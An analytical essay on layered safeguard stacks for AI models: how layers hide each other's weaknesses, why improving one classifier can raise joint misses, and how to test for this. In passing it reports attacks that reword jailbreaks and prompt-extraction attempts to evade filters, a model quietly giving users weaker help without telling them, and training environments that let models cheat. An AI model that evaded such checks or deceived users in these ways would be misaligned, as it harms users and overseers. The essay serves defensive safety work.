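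Modellers first choose their targets and decide how large an error they will tolerate. They run the model with a wide sample of settings and use the results to train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the output for settings they have not tried. For each setting they then compute an implausibility:

I = |target − prediction| / √(σ² + T²)

Here σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and T is the tolerance. If there are several targets, a setting's implausibility is the largest value across them. Modellers discard every setting whose implausibility exceeds a cutoff, usually between 2 and 3, then sample the remaining settings more densely and repeat.

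A developer could apply the same rule to the thresholds of a stack. Suppose the target is a joint miss rate of 4% with a tolerance of half a percentage point, and one combination of thresholds misses 6% of 1,000 harmful requests. The sampling uncertainty is about 0.75 points, so I = 2/√(0.75² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.2, and with a cutoff of 3 the developer would keep the combination. If it missed 6% of 10,000 requests, the uncertainty would fall to 0.24 points and I would rise to 3.6, so the developer would rule it out. The developer would apply the rule only to combinations that miss more than 4%, because missing less is better than the target.

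If the surviving settings include combinations as different as P and Q, the targets are not enough to tell them apart, and compensation may be going unnoticed. If none survive, some part of the system has a fault that tuning cannot remove. When Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues gave the simpler radiation scheme perfect clouds and looked for settings that matched the full reference sunlight, none survived until they raised the tolerance from 3.5 to 9 W/m².

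Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning*, apply the method in stages. They first compare a single column of the model's atmosphere with detailed simulations of the same clouds, then tune the global model using only the settings that pass this comparison. They aim to get "things right for the right reasons". They also warn that changing one setting at a time, as modellers usually do, hides compensation between settings.

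The equivalent for safeguards is to limit each layer's own miss rate before tuning the stack. A rule that no layer may miss more than 25% would exclude P and keep Q. Such limits may not remove all compensation. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues point out that preventing it in one part of a system can push it into another.

### Testing layers alone and switching them off

The most direct way to tell P from Q is to run each layer separately on unfiltered cases, as in the measurements of overlap, and compare the results with those of the unprotected model. Separate tests do not show how the layers affect one another once a developer combines them.

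A layer-off test is run away from live users and disables one layer while leaving the rest of the stack in place. P misses 40% of harmful requests without its filter and 10% without its classifier. SecureBio used this kind of test to find the collapse in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals.

The test can mislead when layers back each other up. If two layers miss the same 10% of cases, switching off either one changes nothing. A developer might conclude that neither is needed, remove both and lose all the protection. To avoid this, testers have to switch off groups of layers as well as single ones. Five layers have 32 on-off combinations, and testing them all is feasible if the test is automated but expensive if people have to judge the results.

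When layers are added one at a time, the gain measured for each depends on the order. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) reports such a test on an AI research agent. The defense success rate rose from 32.4% to 45.1% with a guard on the input, to 48.4% with another on the agent's plan, and to 53.7% with all the guards. The paper credits the input guard with the largest gain, but that guard was also added first. In stack P, if the filter is added first, it stops 90 of every 100 harmful requests and the classifier stops 6 more. If the classifier is added first, it stops 60 and the filter stops another 36.

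Turning a layer "off" can also mean several things. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested a gateway their group had built to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. They ran 25,000 prompts through it, half of them attacks. The early stages sent 7,453 uncertain prompts to a classifier, and the gateway blocked any prompt that remained unresolved.

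| What "off" does with the uncertain prompts | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Passes them on as allowed | 674 |
| Leaves them unresolved, so that the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| Treats them as attacks, which is the gateway's own fallback | 12 |

When "off" meant "allowed", 673 more attacks got through, mostly because the prompts were no longer in the state in which the gateway blocks by default. This result would usually be read as showing that the classifier had been catching those attacks. The gateway's designers chose the default deliberately, so it was not undesigned protection, but a developer who misread the test in this way might relax the default, expecting the classifier to catch the attacks.

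Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defenses and found that researchers had measured what the parts contributed in 16 of them by removing or isolating those parts. Only one evaluation fully specified what happened to the requests that the missing part would have received.

### Replacing a layer's answers

Testers can avoid this ambiguity by leaving a layer in place and overriding its output. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş set the classifier's output to "attack" every time, which changed 12 decisions, all for the better. When they set it to "harmless" every time, 140 decisions changed, all for the worse. The classifier's output could therefore affect only 152 of the 25,000 decisions. All 152 involved attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than one that always output "attack".

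The quality of the classifier hardly mattered, because the gateway almost never acted on a "harmless" label. The classifier labeled 1,342 prompts harmless, but the gateway released only 12 of them, and all 12 were attacks. Switching to a much stronger classifier made no significant difference. These figures come from one unusually strict gateway, but a simulation with publicly available classifiers showed the same pattern whenever almost all the prompts that got through the early stages were attacks.

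Fixed answers show how much a layer can affect the result. To find out what would happen if the layer improved, testers can replace its answers with correct ones. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this with an image-captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017). A detector lists words for what it recognises, a language model turns them into possible captions, and a ranker picks the best one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. Other workers then judged the captions for 1,000 images.

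| Component that the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions to 57.1%. The drop was only seven images and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Workers corrected the list, but the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a worse caption, which described a person. Nushi and colleagues warn that such failures can occur when developers have tuned later components to suppress the errors of earlier ones.

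The method needs adapting for safeguards. If correct labels replace the decisions of a filter that can block requests by itself, every harmful request is stopped and the joint miss rate falls to zero, however weak the other layers are. A more useful test is to have reviewers check the requests the filter blocks and send on any that were blocked without a proper reason. In the crude filter example, reviewers applying the precise filter's standard would release 150 harmful requests. The next layer would miss 60 of them, so the developer would discover the hidden protection before replacing the filter.

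Correct labels work without this adjustment when layers block a case only if both flag it. In the earlier example, a topical classifier and a safety reasoner together missed 19% of harmful cases. Replacing the topical classifier's flags with correct ones would reduce that to 10%, which is the reasoner's own miss rate and the lowest rate that improving the classifier alone could achieve.

Human reviewers make mistakes, and no real improvement will be as good as a perfect replacement, so Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing with only some of the human corrections. Their full set of corrections for the 1,000 images cost $1,850, including the workers' evaluations.

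### Moving thresholds and changing the cases

A developer can also look for compensation by moving along the ridge. In stack P, the developer would loosen the filter and tighten the classifier until the joint miss rate returns to 4%, perhaps at the settings of stack Q. The developer then runs both versions on other languages and topics, much as Golaz and colleagues compared three tunings of one climate model. If the versions respond differently, they differ in a way that matters and that could not be seen from their shared miss rate.

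Moving the thresholds will usually change the false-alarm rate as well. With only two thresholds, the developer may be unable to hold both that rate and the joint miss rate fixed, so they should fix the joint miss rate and report how the false alarms change. The test also cannot find a fault that no threshold affects. A classifier that has never learned to recognise some kind of attack will miss it at any reasonable threshold, just as no setting of the simpler radiation scheme could supply the missing light through the sides of clouds.

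A shift test changes the cases but not the stack, for example by translating the cases, changing their topic or drawing them from a different group of users. Similarly, running the Max Planck model in very different climates made its energy errors easier to see. Testers should record each layer's verdicts as well as the stack's overall result. If the filter's miss rate jumps from 10% to 60% and the classifier's stays at 40%, they know that the classifier had been relying on the filter. If both get worse, the new cases may be harder. A shift test covers only the changes that someone thought to try.

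### Which layer stopped the case, and why

A case that a stack blocks for the wrong reason may get through after a small change. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, found an example in a test of simulated AI services. One service limited each user to five requests per second to curb excessive use, but it had no scrubber, a component that removes passwords and personal data from responses.

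An automated attack that extracted secrets from an undefended service got nothing from one with a rate limit. The attack needed several requests in sequence, and the limit cut it off before the step that leaks the data. A report listing only successful attacks would have shown the leak as fixed. But an attacker who sent the same requests more slowly would stay under the limit, and nothing else on the rate-limited service would stop the leak.

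Maiorano noticed this by listing the threat each control was meant to stop and comparing the list with the test results. Developers can do the same for a stack by recording, for every blocked case, which layer acted and whether it was supposed to handle such cases. They also need shadow runs to show which later layers would have acted.

A classifier usually gives only a score, so it is harder to establish why it blocked something. Testers can change the feature they suspect caused the block while keeping the request harmful. Maiorano had a language model reword attacks to remove their telltale phrases. The block rate of a filter that searched for those phrases then fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. Testers can also send harmless requests that contain the suspicious phrases. A filter that blocks these requests but passes the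 reworded attacks is responding to the wording rather than the danger.

Maiorano's services were simple programs, and the original test had only 17 attack templates. The study shows that a control can provide protection nobody intended, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

### Signs of compensation and their innocent explanations

The results of these tests need interpretation, because each sign of compensation can also have a harmless cause.

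| Sign | How compensation could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The stack misses fewer cases than the layers' separate miss rates predict | A side effect of one layer stops what another misses | The developer chose layers with different strengths, or the sample is small |
| Switching off a layer matters far more than its own verdicts do | An unrecorded rule or default tied to the layer does the work | Switching it off also changed the route that requests take |
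| Correcting a layer makes the stack worse | The old fault was covering for another layer | The correction is faulty, or its threshold needs adjusting |
| A layer stops cases outside its purpose | The protection is a side effect that a later change could remove | The layer is a planned and recorded backup |
| Versions with the same total diverge on new cases | The total was hiding different weaknesses | Bad translations or labels affected one version more |

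A list like this resembles the "error repertoire" that the philosopher O'Loughlin recommends to climate scientists in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The repertoire records the errors they expect and how to recognise each one by its effects. O'Loughlin was answering the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg, who doubt that anyone can trace a climate model's failures to particular parts. They argue that the parts interact too closely and that modellers have built too many later parts around earlier workarounds.

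O'Loughlin replies with cases in which scientists did trace such failures. In one, several models wrongly implied that the ocean carries heat northward across much of the southern hemisphere. The scientists suspected the models' clouds, and replacing the simulated cloud effects with observed ones corrected the direction. In another, modellers traced one model's excessive warmth to its cloud components by running it nearly 300 times. So diagnosis is possible but can be laborious. It should be easier in most safeguard stacks, which have far fewer parts and pass simpler signals between them.

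The most convincing diagnoses began with a prediction that could have failed. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues expected the clouds to stop drifting once they changed the target, and the drift largely disappeared. A developer who suspects that the crude filter is hiding a weak second layer can likewise predict that releasing the 150 harmful requests will add about 60 joint misses. If it adds only five, the suspicion was wrong and the second layer handles those requests well.

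## Why improving one layer can weaken the whole

The precise filter in the earlier example missed more harmful requests than the crude one, so more of them got through the stack. But a stack can become weaker even when the new version of a layer misses fewer harmful requests.

In the two-type example, layer A catches type 1 cases well and layer B catches type 2 cases well. Suppose the developer retrains B to fix its weakness on type 1.

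| | Type 1 | Type 2 | All harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by layer A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Missed by layer B before retraining | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Missed by layer B after retraining | 1% | 15% | 8% |
| Missed by both before retraining | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Missed by both after retraining | 0.02% | 2.7% | 1.36% |

Retraining lowers B's overall miss rate from 10% to 8%, so a test of B alone would support releasing it. But 136 of every 10,000 harmful cases now get past both layers, up from 36. All but one of the 136 are type 2. Layer A was always weak on those cases, and B no longer makes up for it. The miss correlation φ changes only from −0.07 to 0.07, so a developer monitoring φ could easily overlook the problem.

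### Where the remaining misses fall

If the layers' misses are independent within each type, the effect of retraining B is:

change in joint miss rate = sum over types of (share of cases × A's miss rate × change in B's miss rate)

Type 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.02 × (−0.17) = −0.0017, and type 2 contributes 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.13 = 0.0117. They add up to 0.0100, the rise from 0.36% to 1.36%.

B's average miss rate weights both types equally, but the joint miss rate weights type 2 nine times as heavily as type 1, because A is nine times as likely to miss type 2 cases. B's improvement of 17 percentage points on type 1 could therefore offset a loss of only about 1.9 points on type 2, but B got 13 points worse on type 2. In general, lowering one layer's average miss rate does not make the stack safer if enough of its remaining misses fall on cases that the other layer also misses.

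Testers who have both layers' verdicts on every case can check whether a change to B has increased joint misses without sorting the cases into types. Among the cases that A misses, they count how many B has started to catch and how many it has stopped catching. If the second number is larger, joint misses have risen.

### When an improvement is safe

Changing one layer cannot increase the number of cases that every layer misses if the new version misses only cases the old version also missed, and nothing else changes. Any case that gets past the new stack would also have got past the old one. This holds for any number of layers, however correlated their misses are. If the layer's verdicts vary from run to run, the new version must be no more likely than the old one to miss any given case.

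If retraining had cut B's misses on type 1 to 1% without changing any verdict on type 2, the joint miss rate would have fallen to 0.19%. The precise filter, by contrast, missed everything the crude filter missed and more.

Some changes, such as adding a pattern to a list of blocking rules, meet the condition by design, because the list still catches everything it caught before. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", questions that an old model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. They compared five pairs of successive open models, and in each pair the newer one was more accurate on average, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of programming problems, the old models got between 121 and 296 answers right, and each update broke between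 17 and 40 of those, which was always at least 5%.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller. Training an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, reduced the flips and kept most of the gain. Flips are hard to find by checking only borderline cases. Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated among answers the old model had been unsure of, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

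When an updated layer starts missing a case it used to catch, the whole system misses that case only if the other layers miss it too. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured how often something similar happened among commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text, using results from 2020 to 2022 for three competing systems per task. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment system reduced its error rate on one set of 12,000 texts by 2.5 percentage points. It started getting 78 texts right that Google's and Baidu's systems both got wrong, but it also started getting 78 others wrong that both were already getting wrong. The number of texts that all three systems got wrong did not change.

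Across the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, an average of only 10% of the gain came from cases that both other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains. The systems were rival products rather than layers of one stack, but the result suggests that updates tend to fix cases that other systems already handle.

An upgrade can also make two layers more alike, for example when a developer replaces an old classifier with one built on the same model as the layer next to it. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models with the same base architecture. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions don't seem to explain much of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

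Two models can make fewer shared mistakes even when their errors become more correlated. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two language models judged the same factual claims, either in their written answers or through probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The share of false claims that both models misjudged was 13.3% with written answers and 9.1% with probes, although the correlation between their errors was higher with probes (0.28, compared with 0.25). The probes were accurate enough to outweigh the higher correlation.

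### Repairing the faults that tests find

Developers often improve a layer by testing it and repairing the faults they find. Popov and Littlewood extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to study how this affects a pair of programs. They assume that testers recognise every failure, that programmers fully repair the fault behind it, and that no repair introduces a new fault. Under these assumptions each program's later failures are a subset of its earlier ones, so testing cannot make the pair worse, but the pair may improve less than expected from the gains in each program.

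Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a layer misses case x after developers have tested and repaired it with a set of tests t, called a test suite. Let ζ(x) be the average of this probability over all the suites they might have used. The chance that both layers miss the case is then:

with separate suites: ζ(x)²

with one shared suite: ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

T is a randomly chosen suite, so the variance measures how much the result depends on which suite the developers use. Suppose 40% of all possible layers miss a case, and half of the possible suites would expose the fault.

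| Testing | One layer misses the case | Both miss it | The second misses it if the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| A separate suite for each layer | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| One shared suite | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Both suites on both layers | 10% | 4% | 40% |

Testing both layers with a shared test suite improves each layer as much as testing them with separate suites, but it leaves twice as many joint misses. This is because when the shared suite has a gap, both layers keep their faults in the same place. In this case, the layers' misses were independent before testing but had a correlation of 0.25 after testing with the shared suite.

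Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are expensive to write and cheap to run, running both suites on both programs may still be better than keeping the suites apart. In the example, sharing the suites leaves the joint miss rate at 4% and halves each layer's own miss rate. Sharing can also lower the joint rate when the layers have different faults. If developers built the layers by different methods, the extra term is a covariance instead of a variance. A negative covariance would favour a shared suite, but Popov and Littlewood do not know how realistic that is.

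Shared instructions have a similar effect. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and every team receives the same clarification, it removes the same fault from all the programs, or introduces the same fault into all of them if it is wrong. A correction to a written policy could likewise remove or introduce a fault in every classifier that developers train on it.

Back-to-back testing runs two programs on the same inputs and investigates any difference between their outputs. It takes little effort because nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. It works well if programs that fail together give different wrong outputs, but it cannot detect identical failures. In the worst case that Popov and Littlewood consider, all joint failures are identical, and back-to-back testing improves each program without improving the pair.

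This worst case is normal for safeguards that only block or pass a request, because two layers that miss the same harmful request both pass it and so don't disagree. Suppose two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, so that 1% get past both. A developer who fixed every case where the layers disagreed could cut each layer's miss rate to 1%, but the same 1% would still get past both.

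Popov and Littlewood describe their results as conceptual answers more than practical advice. Their model also gives limits for imperfect testing and repair, as long as repairs introduce no new faults. Neural network updates often violate that condition by causing negative flips, where the new model gets an input wrong that the old one got right.

### Which faults remain

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, studied the same problem by counting faults instead of the inputs that trigger them. Bishop assumes that programmers draw their mistakes from a common pool, in which fault i has probability s(i) of ending up in any one program. The expected share of a program's faults that a second program also contains is:

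β = Σ s(i)² / Σ s(i)

If testing removes faults from both programs in the same order, and that order is unrelated to how common each fault is, β stays about the same. If testers remove faults from at least one program at random, β shrinks in proportion to the faults that remain. In the last column of the table above, the figure likewise stays at 40% under the shared suite and falls from 40% to 20% under separate suites.

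The share of faults that two programs have in common, β, can rise if testing removes the rare faults first. Suppose the pool contains nine faults that each occur in 5% of programs and one that occurs in half of them. β starts at about 29% and rises to 50% once testers have removed the nine rare faults from both programs. The programs now have fewer faults on average, but β is higher because the remaining fault is the one they are most likely to share.

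Bishop also estimates how often two programs fail together when each fails on a share p of inputs:

joint failure rate ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

With β at 1% and p at 10%, the pair fails on about 1.1% of inputs, close to the 1% expected of independent programs. If developers reduce p to 0.1% and β stays at 1%, the pair fails on about 0.0011%, which is 11 times the independent rate. The pair fails far less often than before, but adding the second program now reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 90, compared with 1,000 if the programs were independent. An experiment with many programs from a programming contest found a similar limit, at a factor of around 100.

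Some evidence supports Bishop's assumptions. They predict that about five of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment would have no faults, and six never failed. There is less evidence that testing removes common and rare faults in no particular order, and Bishop calls for further experiments.

Repeating one test method brings diminishing returns, because the faults it missed the first time tend to be the ones it is bad at finding, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of finding each fault in one half of the total and a 10% chance of finding each fault in the other half. On average, one round finds 50% of the faults and two rounds find 59%. If the second round instead used a method with the opposite strengths, the two rounds together would find 91%.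 A developer who keeps attacking a layer with the same automated tool may similarly end up with a layer that is strong only against that tool.

### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining the other parts of a system after a change does not always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement for systems where upstream models pass their output to downstream ones. It occurs when a new upstream model does better than the old one on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse, even after being retrained on the new output.

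Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's error, beyond what no model could avoid, into three parts:

downstream error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

A better upstream model can increase any of three kinds of downstream error. Upstream error arises when the upstream output lacks information that even the best downstream model would need. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would leave a downstream model unable to tell breeds apart. Approximation error arises when the downstream model is too simple to use the new output well. Estimation error arises when the downstream model could use the output but has too little training data to learn how.

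When two upstream models feed the same downstream one, the best version of each depends on the other. Wu and colleagues call the error from a poor match the upstream compatibility error. In one example, two upstream models make opposite errors, and the downstream model combines their outputs into perfect answers. Correcting one upstream model destroys the pattern that the downstream model relied on. In a second example, improving one upstream model makes it identical to the other, so the downstream model loses the extra information that the old version supplied.

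The illustration of opposite errors does not carry over completely to safeguards. If any layer in a stack can block a request, a layer that misses nothing leaves no joint misses. But a partial improvement can weaken the stack, as when retraining made layer B a better classifier overall but worse at catching the requests that A misses.

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians using two cameras. An upstream model estimates disparity, the difference in an object's position between the two images, which is larger for nearby objects. The system converts the disparities into a three-dimensional map, which separate detectors use to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers changed the upstream model's training goal from accurate distances to accurate disparities and then retrained the detectors. They tested two detector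 designs and scored them by average precision, where higher is better.

| | Original upstream model | Improved upstream model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Car detection, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Car detection, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrian detection, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrian detection, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

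Car detection probably suffered because the upstream model became more accurate at close range but less accurate farther away, where most cars were. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Perfect disparities would have helped both detectors greatly, so the harm again came from a partial improvement.

The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the researchers scored that detector only on people within 20 metres, where the disparities had improved. They suspected that noisier data about distant pedestrians had made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained only on nearby pedestrians, the improved upstream model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. A developer who saw only the original scores might have rejected a useful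 upstream model because of a problem with the detector's training data.

Wu and colleagues expected that more complicated interactions could involve three or more models. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) later described a related problem with several changes to one system, a detector of faked medical images that repeatedly revises itself. In one run, the detector accepted seven changes in a single batch. Together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Testing each change separately would not have prevented this, because each was safe individually. Ten further rounds of revision did not restore the balance.

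### Retraining a guard on indirect requests

The monitors and the model's own refusals both treated blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tended to miss the same indirectly worded requests. Karne tried to close this shared gap by retraining one of the monitors, a classifier called Qwen3Guard, but one version of the retraining widened it. Karne used 450 of the study's harmful requests for retraining and kept the other 197 for testing. After each retraining, Karne reset the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

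The main test used 105 indirectly worded requests that the protected model answers, so each one the classifier misses is a joint miss. Karne also measured false alarms on harmless requests that either had indirect wording or contained alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Training data | Caught, of requests the model answers | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words | Caught, persuasive requests |
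|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
| The same, plus safe look-alikes | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |
| The same, plus safe look-alikes | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 4% |

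Retraining the classifier on harmless prompts and on harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording nearly eliminated the cases where both the classifier and the model missed a harmful request. However, the classifier then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because its training data included that wording only in harmful examples. Writing the harmless training requests in the same three wordings reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the harmful requests that the model would answer. With a looser threshold, the original classifier caught only 68% of them, even when it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts.

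The safe look-alikes were 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a common remedy for false alarms. Adding them to training alongside the harmful requests in their original wording reduced false alarms on alarming words from 13.7% to 9.6%. But the share of harmful requests answered by the model that the classifier caught fell from 42% to 4%, below the original classifier's 24%. The look-alikes were mostly indirect requests about sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, so the classifier learned to discount indirect phrasing even when the request was harmful. Its new misses were among the kinds of requests that the model was already weak at refusing.

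The damage was harder to see when Karne added the look-alikes to the version trained on both kinds of request in three wordings. That version still caught 91% of the requests in the main test, but on other benchmarks that use persuasion, such as appeals to authority or evidence, its catch rate fell from 36% to 4%. A developer who tested only on requests like those in the training data would have concluded that the look-alikes were harmless.

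Karne had more success retraining the classifier with harmless requests that contained alarming words and appeared in all three wordings, while penalizing changes to its scores on harmless text. This version raised false alarms on only 4.8% of requests with alarming words and still caught 88% in the main test. It caught 23% of the persuasive requests, compared with 36% without these additions and 8% for the original classifier. Karne concludes that any style of wording that appears under only one label can become a shortcut. The results also held for Llama Guard 3, but Karne retrained the classifiers against only one protected model.

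### Indirect effects on the other layers

Updating one layer can weaken a stack because developers set the thresholds of later layers to suit the output of earlier ones, and those thresholds may no longer fit after the update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests probes that read a model's activations, updating the model but leaving the probe and its threshold unchanged. After an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the probe flagged harmless prompts 2.72 times as often. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 5.3% to 48%.

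The shift can also go the other way. After one update, a probe flagged harmless prompts only about a quarter as often, which would look like an improvement if only false alarms were counted. If the scores of harmful prompts also fell, the probe would miss more of them. Four later training steps of two other models, however, changed the false-alarm rate by at most 14%.

Physical limits can become outdated in the same way. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes an update that rescales the numbers a robot uses for its movements. A safety limit written in the old scale then needs rechecking, even though nobody has edited it.

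An update to one layer also changes the traffic that reaches the next. The precise filter sends 2,430 more harmless requests to the second layer, all containing laboratory terms. If the second layer flags many of these, the developer may adjust it to flag fewer requests and keep the number of alarms manageable, but the layer will then miss more harmful requests. If its catch rate fell from 60% to 50%, the number of harmful requests missed by both layers would rise from 100 to 125.

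Karne's measurements show how large this effect can be. Thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. After Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the second collection, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another, up from 177. Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245.

Improving one layer may also change how human reviewers behave. Wu and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others on how people can perform worse after developers improve the system they work with. A reviewer who has learned where the old classifier makes mistakes may look in the wrong places after an update, and one who rarely finds a mistake may stop looking carefully.

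Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful cases, and a reviewer who checks everything it passes misses 20% of the harmful cases that remain, so 2% get through both. A new classifier misses only 6%. If the reviewer's miss rate stays at 20%, 1.2% get through, but if it rises to 40%, 2.4% get through, which is worse than before. The reviewer's miss rate could rise even if the reviewer is just as attentive, because the harmful cases that get past a better classifier may also be harder for people to recognise.

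## Recorded cases in which a fix exposed another fault

The Max Planck team could trace the side effects of its corrections because it had the whole model to experiment on. Confirmed cases of the same kind are harder to find in deployed stacks of AI safeguards. Anthropic has disclosed a serious lapse in such a stack, but it happened because a layer was off, not because one had been improved. Closer parallels come from a radiation machine, the training of a chatbot and a coding tool.

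### Eleven months without biology classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in this safeguard, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening too weak to stop even a relatively unsophisticated attacker.

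A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so traffic the classifiers would have flagged never reached a reviewer, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on the blog ai.rud.is (2026). The classifiers and the reviewers were nominally separate layers, but one setting disabled both. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February 2026, did not cover these platforms and rated the risk very low. The company has since raised that rating to low.

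After finding the gap, Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to search everything people had typed during those months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, although Sonnet 5 could have missed some harmful conversations. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

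In this case, a barrier was removed. No error had cancelled another, and no repair revealed the gap. A simple end-to-end test would probably have caught it at the start by sending a known harmful request through every route to the models and checking that each route produced both a block and a log entry.

In June 2026, Anthropic changed one part of a deployed safeguard and had to adjust another. Its Fable 5 model had been identifying requests related to developing frontier language models and giving less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible and now openly sends flagged requests to an older model, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the classifier has to flag more requests, including more harmless ones, because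 people can get around a visible safeguard more easily. Anthropic had chosen secrecy partly because it allowed a narrower classifier, so the change did not expose a hidden fault.

### Why outsiders rarely see such cases

LawAI points out in a commentary on mandatory reporting that companies may be reluctant to report serious incidents, and that governments know much less about the technology than the companies do. The Next Web found no rival developer that had made a disclosure comparable to Anthropic's.

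Even a company willing to report such a case may lack the evidence, because no alert goes off when all the layers miss the same request. Outside testers usually see only whether the stack blocked a request, which is not enough to tell stack P from stack Q. When a developer changes several layers in one release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, outsiders cannot tell which change caused a difference in the result.

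Human decisions can also make the record misleading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. The monitors flagged some environments that let a model cheat, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anyone who judged the monitors by how many flags the reviewers upheld would have underestimated their accuracy and might have tuned them to flag less.

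### The Therac-25 and the fuses in Chicago

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Two of these, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, involved a software fault that also existed in an older machine, the Therac-20, where it had not harmed patients.

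The fault involved corrections that the operator typed. The machine could treat patients with X-rays or electrons, and the operator typed "x" or "e" to choose. The program then spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. It checked for corrections only during the first of several short delays in that period, so it could miss a correction made after that. Another part of the program still registered the correction and moved the equipment that shapes the beam. The machine could then fire with some settings for X-rays and others for electrons, and the software apparently did not check that they matched.

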